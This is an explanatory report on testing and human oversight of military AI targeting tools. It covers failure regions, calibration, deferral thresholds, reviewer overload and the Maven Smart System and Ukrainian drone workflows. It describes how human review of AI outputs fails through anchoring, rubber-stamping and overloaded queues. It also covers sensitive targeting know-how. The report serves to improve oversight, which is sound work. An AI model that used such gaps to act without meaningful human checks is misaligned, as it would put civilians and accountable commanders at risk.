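Language models also tend to agree with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. An officer who asks a model to explain why a building is a command post may get a list of reasons, while a colleague who asks what the building is may get a more doubtful answer. The failure region therefore includes leading questions, and testers who ask only neutral ones will miss that part of it.

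### How testers map them

Testers begin by listing the conditions in which the force intends to use the tool. Self-driving car engineers call these conditions the operational design domain. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that they are part of any claim about performance. A claim that a tool is "90% accurate" can therefore be checked only if it includes the conditions, such as "on daylight images of open desert, taken at an oblique angle."

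**Splitting the results by condition.** The testers then score the tool separately in each condition, as in the table of desert, towns and forest. Covering every combination of conditions is difficult because there are so many. Five kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather, three sensor angles, four seasons and ten target types make 2,400 combinations, which would require 240,000 images at 100 per combination. Testers can instead pick a smaller set in which every pair of conditions occurs at least once. That takes at least 50 combinations, but testers can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions are present together, such as snow, forest and a steep angle.

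Small samples can also make a tool appear to have failure regions that don't exist. A tool that is right 90% of the time in every condition has about a 1.3% chance of getting four or more images wrong out of ten. With 20 conditions and ten images of each, the chance that at least one condition looks this bad is about 23%. Testers should therefore collect new images from any condition that looks weak before they call it a failure region.

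Another weakness of standard test designs is that they sample some points and assume performance changes smoothly between them, which suits an aircraft better than a neural network. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that these designs tend to make learned systems look more predictable than they are. It recommends measuring worst-case performance separately from average performance, by having testers or a program in a simulator search for failures and use the result of each trial to choose the next. The guidebook adds that mathematical proofs can sometimes put a limit on a model's worst error.

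Testers check a tool's confidence scores by drawing a calibration curve. They sort its reports into bins by stated confidence, then plot each bin's average confidence against the share of its reports that were correct. A perfectly calibrated tool gives a diagonal line. Here is a hypothetical bin of 200 reports with a confidence of about 90%. The figures for the overhead view follow Simpson's case.

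| Sensor angle | Reports | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oblique | 160 | 152 | 95% |
| Near-vertical | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| Both together | 200 | 162 | 81% |

On the curve, this bin appears at 90% confidence and 81% correct, a gap of 9 points that many users would accept. Split by angle, the tool turns out to be slightly too modest in the oblique view and 65 points too confident from overhead. The usual summary figure hides the problem even better. It is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps over all the bins:

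ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |correct_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of reports in bin b, N is the total number of reports, and the last two terms are the share of the bin's reports that were correct and their average confidence. If the tool made 1,000 reports altogether, this bin would add only 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 points. A force that uses confidence scores to decide which cases go to a human needs a separate curve for each important condition.

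**Detecting unfamiliar inputs.** Software can also flag images that are unlike anything in the training data. In one common method, the model converts each image into a list of numbers, and the program measures how far a new image's numbers are from those of the training images. If the distance exceeds a cut-off, the program marks the image as unfamiliar. Such a detector might well have flagged Simpson's overhead images, regardless of the confidence the recogniser reported.

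If engineers set the cut-off so that 5% of ordinary images trigger a warning, analysts who receive 10,000 ordinary images a day will get 500 needless warnings. A looser cut-off lets more strange images through. The method also can't detect a change that leaves the image looking normal, such as a school bus filled with soldiers instead of children, or a good decoy, which is designed to look familiar. Larwood and colleagues suggest that a system could notify its operator when it nears the edge of its design domain, but they caution that the edge may be hard to detect and that there is no settled way to validate such domains.

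Field trials expose a tool to dust, poor connections and hurried users, which tests on stored images leave out. According to UAS Vision, Maven's software was first tried in the Middle East in 2017, where it helped analysts identify objects in video from a small ScanEagle drone. It was right about 60% of the time after a few days and about 80% just over a week into the trial, after several software updates. (The task was to recognise people, cars and types of building, so these figures aren't comparable with Bloomberg's from 2024.) The 18th Airborne Corps later ran at least ten rounds of an exercise called Scarlet Dragon while developing the Maven Smart System, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. Repeated trials are the best way to find problems nobody thought to list, but only if the location varies, because ten exercises in similar terrain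 may mostly confirm that the tool works there.

Once the tool is in service, analysts can keep a log of its wrong reports, noting the terrain, weather, angle and target type for each. If the same conditions keep appearing, testers have a possible failure region to investigate. *Principles into Practice*, a British training card on military AI, calls for this cycle of assessing the tool regularly, reporting malfunctions and acting on the reports. The log will leave out most misses and any false alarms that analysts accepted as correct, so staff also have to take a random sample of images, including some in which the tool reported nothing, and re-examine them using better evidence.

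Test findings are of little use unless they reach the people who use the tool. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends model cards, which describe a model's purpose and known shortcomings, and data cards, which describe where the training data came from and how developers processed it. Powell and Oswald (2024), in a report for Britain's Alan Turing Institute, offer a template for a national security system card, which covers a whole system rather than one model. For an image analyst, a useful entry would be short and specific: "Right 40% of the time in forest. Not tested in snow. Confidence scores unreliable from directly overhead." A card that gives only average accuracy could do harm, because it makes the figure look official even though it may not apply to that day's conditions.

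### What American and British guidance asks for

Most of these methods appear in American guidance, though not always in its central rules. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) follows an imaginary targeting system through the Pentagon's process for buying software. The core instructions require a test strategy and set general expectations for it, but they give less detail on how a system should perform as conditions vary or how to describe the limits within which it works. That detail comes from supplementary guidance issued by the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. A programme that follows only the core instructions could therefore complete its test plan while barely covering how the system performs in conditions such as forest or snow.

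Britain's main directive is the UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024), which governs how the ministry develops and uses AI. According to its separate guidance on testing, updated in January 2026, the ministry evaluates equipment under "operationally-representative conditions". In an analysis summarised in PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow found eight areas of difficulty in putting the directive into practice, including managing evidence and dealing with the interaction between people and AI. They regard the directive as a foundation that still needs better methods, more guidance and more capable organisations. Both countries, then, have told their testers more clearly what to establish about an AI system than how to establish it.

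### Conditions nobody tested

All of these methods can find failures only under conditions that someone has thought of or met in a trial, and war produces new conditions. The enemy may repaint its vehicles, smoke from burning oil may cover a city, or a ceasefire may fill a military road with returning families. Testing therefore cannot find every failure region before a force starts to use the tool.

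Good test results don't show how a tool will perform in conditions that weren't tested. If a tool makes no errors on 300 randomly chosen images, testers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 1% (a rule of thumb that divides 3 by the number of trials), but only for the conditions from which they drew the images. If none of the 300 showed smoke, testers still don't know how often the tool fails in smoke. Kuntz makes a related point that commanders need to know whether a model that worked in the past will work in a future battle that nobody can fully describe.

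Testers largely accept this and make narrower claims. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices to see whether they would work for AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own sources and tools. It concluded that the public record can't support broad claims about how such systems behave. Claims limited to a defined kind of mission are still possible if the methods mature. For a launcher detector, such a claim might cover one region, one season and two sensor angles, and anything outside those limits would count as untested.

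The second part of their answer is to keep testing after the tool enters service. A force would introduce it in stages, monitor its behaviour, periodically remeasure its performance and put an expiry date on the evidence. A named person would be responsible for any remaining uncertainty. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) also treats maintaining assurance during operations as a separate phase. This departs from the usual assumption that test results stay valid until someone changes the software. That assumption fails for agents, which build up memory and can behave differently a few weeks later without an update. It also fails for a fixed detector, because its test results go out of date when its surroundings change, for example when trees come into leaf.

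Richard and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred most of these problems from the properties of agents and ran no experiments. They also acknowledge that classified programmes may already do better than the public documents suggest. Their proposals are sensible, but nobody has yet shown publicly that they work in a war.

Other approaches are meant to limit the damage from unforeseen failures. Kuntz expects models trained on several kinds of sensor data, such as heat and metal content as well as appearance, to stay more reliable when one of them changes. Major General Luke Cropsey, who led the US Air Force's work on battle networks, preferred to restrict AI to narrow uses. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, he argued that people then still have a fairly good sense of what the results should look like and can check them. Checking takes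 time, though, and Manson told GZERO Media that the pace of targeting with Maven is eroding the ability to cross-check.

Monitoring also reveals a failure only as quickly as staff can check the tool's reports. Suppose a detector enters an unknown failure region and the share of its reports that are correct drops from 90% to 40%. If staff can independently check 20 reports a day, they should find about 12 wrong instead of the usual 2, and will know by the end of the day that something has changed. If they can check only one a day, it may take most of a week. Until then, they will keep treating the reports as 90% reliable, including in any decision to approve a strike.

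## Dividing the work between machine and human

Suppose testers find that a detector's launcher reports are correct only 40% of the time in forest, compared with 90% in open desert. Writing those figures on a system card helps only if someone also decides what an analyst must do with a forest report. The force could switch the tool off over forest, require a second source for every forest report, or have the analyst study the image before seeing the tool's label. Each choice catches some errors, misses others, and takes up staff time.

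### Who looks first

In the usual arrangement, the machine flags an object and a person confirms or rejects it. This works well for false alarms that look wrong on inspection, and where few reports are wrong, even a mediocre reviewer is enough. If 10 of 100 desert reports are wrong, a reviewer who keeps 95% of the true reports but rejects only 60% of the false ones approves 85 or 86 true reports and about 4 false ones, so about 96% of the approved reports are correct. If 60 of 100 forest reports are wrong, the same reviewer approves 38 true reports and 24 false ones, so only about 61% of the approved reports are correct.

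Confirmation alone therefore can't make the tool safe in a bad failure region unless reviewers are very good at rejecting its particular mistakes. It also can't find the launchers the tool missed. Reviewers who see the machine's answer first tend to start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) models how well a person and an AI do together, and includes anchoring only for workflows where the person sees the AI's answer before forming a judgement.

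The analyst can avoid anchoring on the AI's label by deciding first. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) used a standard experimental format for this, the judge-advisor system. Participants made a prediction and rated their confidence, saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and then gave a final answer. In an intelligence cell, the analyst would mark the plain image "launcher", "lorry" or "unsure" before the software showed its label. If the cell records both answers, it can count how often analysts corrected a mistake after seeing the label and how often they switched from a correct answer to a wrong one.

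Some evidence from medicine suggests that a second opinion given after an initial decision makes people think again. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of time-critical medical cases, participants said that the system's recommendation often arrived after they had made an initial decision. Several said that a recommendation they disagreed with prompted them to reflect, though these self-reports don't prove that they decided better. In two instances, the recommendation was correct but the participant ran out of time before deciding.

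Analysts take longer when they decide before seeing the AI's answer, because they have to assess each image without help. Deciding first also doesn't help them find targets the software missed if the software still chooses which images they see. Analysts can save time by working alone and consulting the AI only when unsure, but this doesn't catch confident mistakes, since an analyst who is certain that a decoy is a launcher won't consult it.

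### A second source

Evidence that the software didn't use, such as a radar image, can be more useful than a second look at the same picture. Suppose a second source supports 90% of true reports and 10% of false ones. Its support multiplies the odds that a report is correct by nine, which raises the probability that a forest report is correct from 40% to about 86%. The analyst doesn't have to be better than the detector at reading the picture to get this gain.

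The gain disappears if the second source isn't independent. Another photograph from the same angle will show the same decoy. Two intelligence reports may come from one informant. An officer who searches for radio traffic because the software flagged a launcher may find a message that seems to fit. Suitable sensors are also scarce, and a mobile launcher may leave before a radar satellite passes over.

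A second person can also provide an independent check. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares the usual arrangement, in which the AI advises a person, with one in which a person and the AI judge separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. When each person is right with probability h and the AI with probability a, and their errors are independent, the accuracy of the second arrangement is

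h × a + h × (1 − a) × h + (1 − h) × a × h

The first term covers cases where the person and the AI are both right. The other two cover cases where only one of them is right and the tie-breaker sides with that one. If people and the AI are each right 80% of the time, the final answer is right 89.6% of the time. The tie-breaker reviews 32% of cases, so 1,000 reports require 1,320 human judgements.

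With the same 80% figures, a person who takes advice from the AI can match the accuracy of the tie-breaker arrangement only if they are good at telling right advice from wrong. Suppose people who would have been wrong alone accept correct advice 80% of the time, and people who would have been right alone accept wrong advice 50% of the time. Their accuracy is then 84.8%. To match the tie-breaker arrangement, they would need a gap of 60 percentage points between the two acceptance rates instead of 30.

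The formula assumes independent errors, and a good decoy violates that assumption. If the decoy fools both the first analyst and the software, their answers match and the case never reaches the second person, who breaks ties. A force that uses this arrangement should therefore also send the second person some of the cases where the answers match.

### When the machine should pass a case on

With enough staff, people can review every case. Otherwise, they need a rule for choosing which cases to review. This deferral rule can be worked out by weighing the harm from mistakes against the staff time that review takes.

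Let p be the probability that the tool's answer is correct, C the cost of acting on a wrong answer, and r the cost of having a person review the case. If the force accepts the answer without review, its expected cost is (1 − p) × C. If a person reviews the case and always gets it right, the cost is r. Review is therefore worthwhile when

(1 − p) × C > r

which is the same as p < 1 − r/C. The threshold is p* = 1 − r/C, and any case with a lower probability goes to a human. If a wrong answer costs 1,000 times as much as a review, the threshold is 0.999. If it costs only 20 times as much, the threshold is 0.95.

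Chow published the basic version of this rule in 1970 as a "reject option", which let a recognition system decline to answer. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) restates it with a review cost that can vary from case to case. Another method, "learning to defer", trains the model and the deferral rule together. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) credits it to Madras and colleagues (2018) and to Mozannar and Sontag (2020). Such a system can learn that analysts do better than the software in forest but worse in desert, and divide the cases accordingly.

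The same reasoning can help with misses if the two kinds of error are weighted separately. Suppose a false alarm is 1,000 times as bad as having a person review an object, and a miss is 50 times as bad. The software can then report a launcher without review only if the probability that the object is a launcher is above 99.9%, and can ignore the object only if that probability is below 2%. Everything in between goes to a person, including many objects that the software would otherwise have ignored. The workload may be heavy, but this is one of the few designs that puts possible misses in front of a reviewer.

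Reviewers also make mistakes. If they get a share e of the referred cases wrong, review costs r + e × C and the threshold drops to 1 − r/C − e. With C at 1,000 times r and a 5% error rate, the threshold falls from 0.999 to 0.949. For cases between those two figures, sending the case to a reviewer would on average be worse than accepting the machine's answer. A force may still want a person to approve those cases, for example so that someone is responsible for the decision.

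### Why confidence isn't enough

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only with the exact probability that an answer is correct, which nobody has in practice. The software supplies only an estimate, in the form of a confidence score. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues showed that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes of object.

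The US Air Force program that was 90% confident and about 25% correct shows how badly a confidence threshold can fail. If an error cost five times as much as a review, the threshold would be 0.8. People would review only the reports below it, and those with 90% confidence would pass unchecked even though about three quarters of them would be wrong. The expected cost of each unchecked report would be 0.75 × 5r, or nearly four times the cost of reviewing it.

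The rule doesn't require an exact probability, only a correct estimate of whether it is above or below the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with a threshold of 0.8, where it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. A threshold of 0.999 leaves almost no room for such imprecision. If a tool is right 99% of the time, the expected harm from its errors would be ten times the burden of review. To show with 95% confidence that a tool meets the 0.999 standard, testers would need about 3,000 consecutive correct answers in each condition. Few forces have that many labelled images of enemy launchers in forest. For strikes, the rule therefore sends every case to a person in practice.

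This is why a workflow also needs bans that apply regardless of the confidence score. A ban might cover terrain such as forest, a class such as vehicles that civilians also drive, or a time such as night or the weeks after the leaves come out. Staff must be able to tell when a ban applies without relying on the tool, for example by checking a map for forest, a weather report for snow, or the sensor's log for the viewing angle. Larwood and colleagues suggest adding a safety margin around the conditions in which a force expects to use a system. For example, testers might require a detector to work at a viewing angle of 70 degrees but allow its use only up to 60.

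Banning the tool in certain conditions prevents its errors there but also loses its correct reports, which in forest would be 40 out of every 100. A ban also doesn't help in conditions that nobody yet knows are dangerous. A milder rule would let the tool point to objects in forest but not count its label as evidence. Forces can also ban one function and keep the rest of the system. In the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, one developer says its weapon has no automatic shooting option because of concerns over friendly fire. The developer could enable the feature but wants more feedback from ground forces on when it is safe.

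Approval from a more senior officer or a second authority may catch a different problem, a poor judgement about whether the attack is worth the harm. It makes sense to require this approval when a strike could kill many civilians, because C is then much larger. But a senior officer who sees only a summary will probably not notice that the supposed launcher is a lorry. Senior officers also have little time, so r rises along with C, and they are more likely to only glance at each case if they are sent too many.

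### What a fixed staff can check

If a tool produces 1,000 reports a day and each takes two minutes to check, checking them all takes about 33 analyst-hours. At five minutes each, it takes about 83. Assuming an analyst can do six hours of careful checking in a shift, the force needs six analysts in the first case and fourteen in the second.

Now suppose that the force has six analysts, or 36 hours of checking a day, and the number of reports grows.

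| Reports a day | Hours needed at 2 minutes each | Hours needed at 5 minutes each | Time per report with 36 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 33 | 83 | 130 seconds |
| 2,000 | 67 | 167 | 65 seconds |
| 5,000 | 167 | 417 | 26 seconds |

At 5,000 reports a day, the analysts can give each one 26 seconds. If they spend two minutes on each, they will check only 1,080 a day and the backlog will grow by 3,920 a day. Many of those reports will be useless by the time anyone opens them because the vehicles will have moved. The force could also set the tool to report less, but it would then miss more vehicles. Giving each report 26 seconds is the most dangerous option because the records will still show that a person approved every one.

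*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists this among the risks of military decision-support systems. Leaders who see software assemble information quickly may underestimate how many people and how much time the remaining judgements need. Officers may also check less because they assume the system has already compared its sources. The report stresses that the software saves staff time, but commanders who expect that saving may cut the people who would have done the checking.

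Saketos and colleagues account for the queue in the deferral rule. They replace r, the penalty for a review, with M, which also includes the future penalty for lengthening the queue. If a backlog makes M ten times as large as r, and the penalty for an error is 1,000 times r, the threshold drops from 0.999 to 0.99, so the software decides more cases alone while the experts are busy. In a test with 50,000 queries from a set of medical questions, accounting for the queue proved essential whenever experts couldn't keep up.

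When the experts' queue is full in this model, the system has to accept the machine's answer. That is sensible for a question-answering service but dangerous for strikes. A targeting procedure also needs the option to hold or drop a report. The model also assumes that the experts are always right, however long they have been working.

Reviewers tire, and Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, built a system that allows for this. They cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, more than triple the usual 50. One of their simulated reviewers starts at 90% accuracy, warms up to 100% and then declines towards 70% as cases accumulate. The system considers the reviewer's workload when deciding whether to refer a case, and it was more accurate than earlier methods that referred the same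 share of cases. All the reviewers were simulated, so the size of the gain may not carry over to real analysts. A force could still apply the idea without new software by rotating analysts and giving them the forest reports early in the shift.

Knowing where the AI tends to fail also helps reviewers use their time well. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on the AI's known weaknesses and on borderline grades. The workshops collected people's impressions and didn't measure how many errors each approach caught. Concentrating on known weaknesses should still help, because a minute spent on a forest report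 is likely to catch more errors than a minute spent on a desert one.

### Strikes, ammunition and drones

Strike nomination justifies the most demanding review because a wrong strike can't be undone, and the force may never learn that it was wrong. Each nomination therefore needs an analyst to examine both the image and a source the detector didn't use. In conditions where the detector is banned, the analyst has to search without it.

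Ammunition resupply is more forgiving. At present, according to the U.S. Army's *From Reactive to Proactive*, logistics planners at the 18th Airborne Corps have to contact subordinate units constantly and add up their ammunition stocks by hand. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose extending Maven to do much of this work for artillery. The process has four steps:

1. Forecast how much ammunition the units will need, from planned targets and the pace of operations.
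2. Collect figures on what each unit has and has fired.
3. Draft the ammunition order.
4. Plan the delivery routes and transport.

The system would keep an up-to-date draft order, which a commander would review before sending. Nobody has fielded it yet.

A mistaken order for 400 shells usually leads to a wasted lorry trip or a delay, and staff can correct it the next day. If such an error costs 20 times as much as a review, the threshold is 0.95, so software could handle many routine orders alone. Staff would still want to review an order for a battery that is about to run out of shells mid-battle, because a mistake could get people killed. The reviewer also needs something reliable to check the order against. Units' stock reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate, and if the software drafted the order from a bad report, a commander who compares the two will find that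 they match. Calling the battery to ask what it has left would be a better check.

Stars and Stripes (2025) reported that in a separate US Army experiment, a machine-learning model for ammunition supply made 27,300 forecasts with 74% accuracy. Checking them all at two minutes each would take 910 hours, so it would make more sense to review only the largest and most urgent orders. The army can also compare every forecast with what units eventually used, to find errors in the ones nobody reviewed.

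With Ukrainian attack drones, by contrast, a person chooses the target and software completes the approach. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes this process for VGI-9, a widely used system. The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target on the video feed, confirms it and locks on. The software then steers the drone to the selected point. If the radio link still works, the pilot can make small adjustments, for instance towards the thinner armour on a tank.

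The machine takes over for the final approach, where the human pilot is weakest. Jamming near the target often cuts the link during the last few hundred metres, and signal delays make moving vehicles hard to hit. Based on interviews with officials and manufacturers, some of whom sell these systems, CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. It also found that highly skilled pilots reach 30–50% without help, so they would gain less. Reuters' *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (2025) cites a pilot who said that without AI guidance the unit could not have hit a recent target, apparently a Russian tank, 20 kilometres away.

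The pilot's confirmation can stop the drone from attacking the wrong kind of vehicle, but it can't prevent errors after the lock. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. A Ukrainian pilot whose unit tested AI targeting told Euromaidan Press that it performed badly against vehicles on uneven ground. If a civilian walks up to the target after the link has failed, nobody can call the drone off. Pilots therefore need rules about when to lock on as well as what to lock on to. They might, for example, keep manual control near houses, even if they lose some drones to jamming.

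Newer drones give the software a larger role. The American-made Hornet, a fixed-wing attack drone, highlights objects automatically, and an operator then approves the selected targets, according to UNITED24 Media. This has all the weaknesses of having a person confirm a machine's suggestion. An officer from Ukraine's Azov corps said in The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* that the AI can identify and attack a target without an operator. Corps policy is for the operator to decide, because the corps does not want to rely too much on AI.

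A policy of this kind is easier to abandon than a technical limit, and the temptation to do so may grow. Ukraine used an average of more than 100 Hornet loitering munitions a day over three months, according to *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026). The Azov officer said that the automation lets his corps launch several drones at once. If two of them find possible targets at the same moment, an operator has to hurry one decision or let a target go. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) notes that Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. This rule protects against error only if operators have time to examine each target.

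### Putting the rules in writing

For the launcher detector, a unit could turn its test results into a short table of instructions. This one is hypothetical.

| Condition | What the detector may do | What staff must do before nominating a target |
|---|---|---|
| Open desert, oblique view | Flag and label objects | Confirm on the image and find one other source |
| Forest | Flag objects with labels hidden | Identify the object first, then find a source from another type of sensor |
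| Snow, or view from directly overhead | Nothing | Search unaided and find one other source |
| Civilians likely nearby | As above for the terrain | As above, and have a second authority view the footage |

*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), a two-part article for the US National Defense University, begins with a problem that rules requiring human approval often don't address. Software ranks and filters information before a person sees it, so the person may be choosing freely from a set of options that the software has already narrowed.

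In the second part, Annett and Giordano set out five levels of autonomy and the kind of human involvement each requires. At the lowest level, where the AI finds patterns and makes recommendations, operators must interpret and validate its output. At the second, where it starts to shape courses of action, they must question its assumptions. At the third, where it carries out limited tasks, the force must build in points for intervention and enforce regular reviews, because passive monitoring isn't enough. At the two highest levels, humans exercise control mostly through design, validation before deployment and limits in doctrine. Their proposed command model adds mandatory human checkpoints at "defined escalation thresholds" and auditable decision logs.

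The model makes clear that the human's job has to change as the software does more, but it gives no values for the thresholds. A staff can't apply a checkpoint until someone decides, for example, how many nearby civilians should trigger it.

A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, comes closer to what a unit could use. In its scenario, a recommendation arrives at 2:47 a.m. from an ally's AI model with a confidence of 0.94. The commander has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has 30 seconds to advise. If a wrongful strike costs 1,000 times as much as a review, accepting that recommendation unchecked has an expected cost of 60 reviews, even if the 0.94 is accurate. The commander has no standard procedure and has to invent one. The article offers five drafts for units to adapt:

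- **Confidence call-and-response:** The operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's name and any warning about the data. The commander acknowledges each one aloud.
- **Bias flag:** Staff mark a recommendation if the training data are of unknown origin, an ally supplied it, or the model has recently changed.
- **Second pair of eyes:** Another authority must approve strikes above a set level of expected harm, or those that an ally's system recommends.
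- **Legal script:** The legal officer asks five set questions.
- **After-action review:** The unit records the model, its confidence, the evidence used to verify the target and any data flags, then passes the record up for wider review.

The most useful item is probably the first question in the legal script, which asks whether the target is lawful on evidence "independent of the AI". If the answer is no, the problem is known before the strike. The call-and-response is weaker because a commander can repeat "zero point nine four" without learning whether the tool's scores are reliable. Adding the measured accuracy for that day's terrain would help. The bias flag changes only the paperwork and the later review, and doesn't stop a strike. Time is a problem for all of them. The legal script, for example, allows 30 seconds for five questions, or six seconds each. The article offers these as drafts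 to start discussion and doesn't report any trials, so a unit should time them in an exercise before relying on them.

### Learning from corrections

The force can learn about the tool from each report a reviewer rejects. Suppose that in one week analysts reject 34 of 60 forest reports and 12 of 120 desert reports. The unit can require a second source for forest reports the same day. Engineers can also add the rejected images to the training data, but a new model may take weeks and must be tested to see whether it is better. The log of rejections should therefore go first to whoever can change the procedure.

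The log can mislead everyone who uses it because it is incomplete. As Saketos and colleagues explain, a deferral system learns the right answer only for cases it sends to an expert, and only after the expert has dealt with them. If the first few forest reports happen to be correct, the system may rate the tool as reliable there and stop referring them. It then gets no data on the errors that would change its estimate. Their algorithm guards against this by using a deliberately low estimate of accuracy until enough reviews have come in. A staff can do the same by starting with full review and relaxing it slowly. It should also keep checking a random sample of the reports it would otherwise accept. If it accepts 1,000 reports a day, checking 5% of them at five minutes each takes about four hours.

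An analyst's approval is a judgment that can be wrong, and retraining can pass the error on to the model. If an analyst approves a decoy as a launcher and engineers use that image to train the next version, the model learns that the decoy is a launcher. Training data should therefore come from cases that later evidence has settled. Damage reports may not be enough to settle a case. Annett and Giordano warn that these reports can pass through the same data systems that supported the original decision.

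Larwood and colleagues suggest monitoring the operators as well, for unusual patterns in what they accept. If an analyst approves 98% of forest reports when 60% of them are wrong, the analyst probably isn't checking. An analyst who rejects nearly everything may have given up on the tool. In either case retraining the model won't help, and the unit should look at the analyst's workload, training and instructions.

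Russian forces in Ukraine keep changing what the software has to recognise. The War Zone reports that Russian crews have painted trucks with zebra stripes and leaf-like swirls to confuse drones. CSIS found that Ukrainian companies prefer small models trained on small datasets, partly because they can retrain them quickly on new battlefield data. Until a retrained model arrives, a unit can tell operators about the painted trucks and have them identify those vehicles themselves instead of using the software's label.

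Updating the model also makes the old instructions unreliable. The new version may do better on striped trucks and worse on plain ones, or its confidence scores may rise without any gain in accuracy. Before the unit lifts a ban, testers should measure the model again in every condition in the table, using images that were not in its training data. Until then, a commander would at least see from the Cove's bias flag for recently changed models that the old error rates may no longer apply.

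## How the Maven Smart System workflow runs

The Maven Smart System is probably the best-documented military AI workflow, although many details are still secret. It is a map-based program that US forces use to find targets, plan strikes and check the results. Perception tools label objects in its imagery, and decision-support tools help staff choose what to do about them.

The Maven Smart System came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon approved in April 2017, when its drones were filming more than its analysts could watch. To win approval, a colleague of Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, the project's future leader, had paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on drone video. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project.

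By the end of that year the team had sent software to Somalia, where special operators found it useless and disconnected it. In Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026), Manson explained that the algorithms had started out recognising things like wedding cakes and bridal veils. They mistook trees for people, rocks for buildings and a cloud for a school bus. In response, the team sent skilled drone analysts to show operators how the software could help. During one raid, it detected someone hiding in the bushes whom no one watching had seen. Another time it quickly detected a farmer in a field that US forces were about to hit, while the people watching took about 40 seconds to spot the farmer. More than half of its detections were still wrong, but operators could check each one and ignore the errors.

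Google worked on the early models but decided in 2018 not to renew its contract, after employees protested. Palantir then built the Maven Smart System as a single place to display the detections. The wider programme, which also supplies the image-recognition models, is still called "Maven".

### One detection, from sensor to strike

The table uses a suspected rocket launcher beside a barn to show how the workflow runs. It draws on two sources. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the Pentagon's public demonstrations, and Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) is based on interviews and a visit to an exercise. The crew's duty to cancel comes from NATO's targeting doctrine, not from the software.

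| Step | What the software does | Who can correct it, and what they see |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor feeds | Puts drone video, satellite images, radar and intelligence reports on one map | An analyst, who can open other sensors' views of the same place |
| Detection | Draws a yellow box around the object and labels it | An analyst, who sees the box and label on the image and confirms or rejects them |
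| Target record | Stores the location, elevation and description | Intelligence staff, who see the record and can compare it with other sources |
| Strike options | Ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could attack | An operator, who sees each option's time to strike, distance and fuel needs |
| Approval | Sends the request up the chain of command | A commander, who sees the request and can refuse it |
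| Strike | Passes the order to the unit | The crew, who may see the target through their own sensors and can cancel |
| Assessment | Shows new images and stores the damage report | An analyst, who sees what was hit and can record a mistake |

The shared map probably helps reviewers more than any other part of the system. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Analysts used to consult separate systems, sometimes through printouts from terminals in different places, and Cukor estimated that collecting the data took 97% of their time. An analyst who doubts the "rocket launcher" label can now check it against a radar image of the barn in the same program, a step that busy staff might once have skipped.

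The yellow box is riskier because the analyst sees the machine's answer first. One officer in Manson's book described agreeing with the software in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." In 2024 Bloomberg reported a senior targeting officer's estimate of 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, or 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes. It's unclear whether the officer in Manson's book accepted the detections because they were good or because he barely checked them. The share of detections that reviewers reject would help to show which, but the Pentagon hasn't published it.

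If the software misses a launcher, it draws no box for an analyst to review. There are too many remaining images for analysts to search themselves. The satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its images.

Once an analyst accepts the box, other people start to work from the record instead of the image. Central Command calls such records "points of interest", a term for everything that comes before a decision to target. In 2022 the 18th Airborne Corps passed points of interest to Ukraine, 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. These records often included an elevation, a time and a slightly imprecise location. The Ukrainians decided whether to fire, which added another check on the software. But anyone who received only those details couldn't check the label against the image, and would have had to find out independently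 what was at the location.

The ranking of strike options can't reveal a wrong label either. An operator may notice that the top-ranked aircraft is short of fuel and pick another, but time, distance and fuel don't show whether the object is a launcher.

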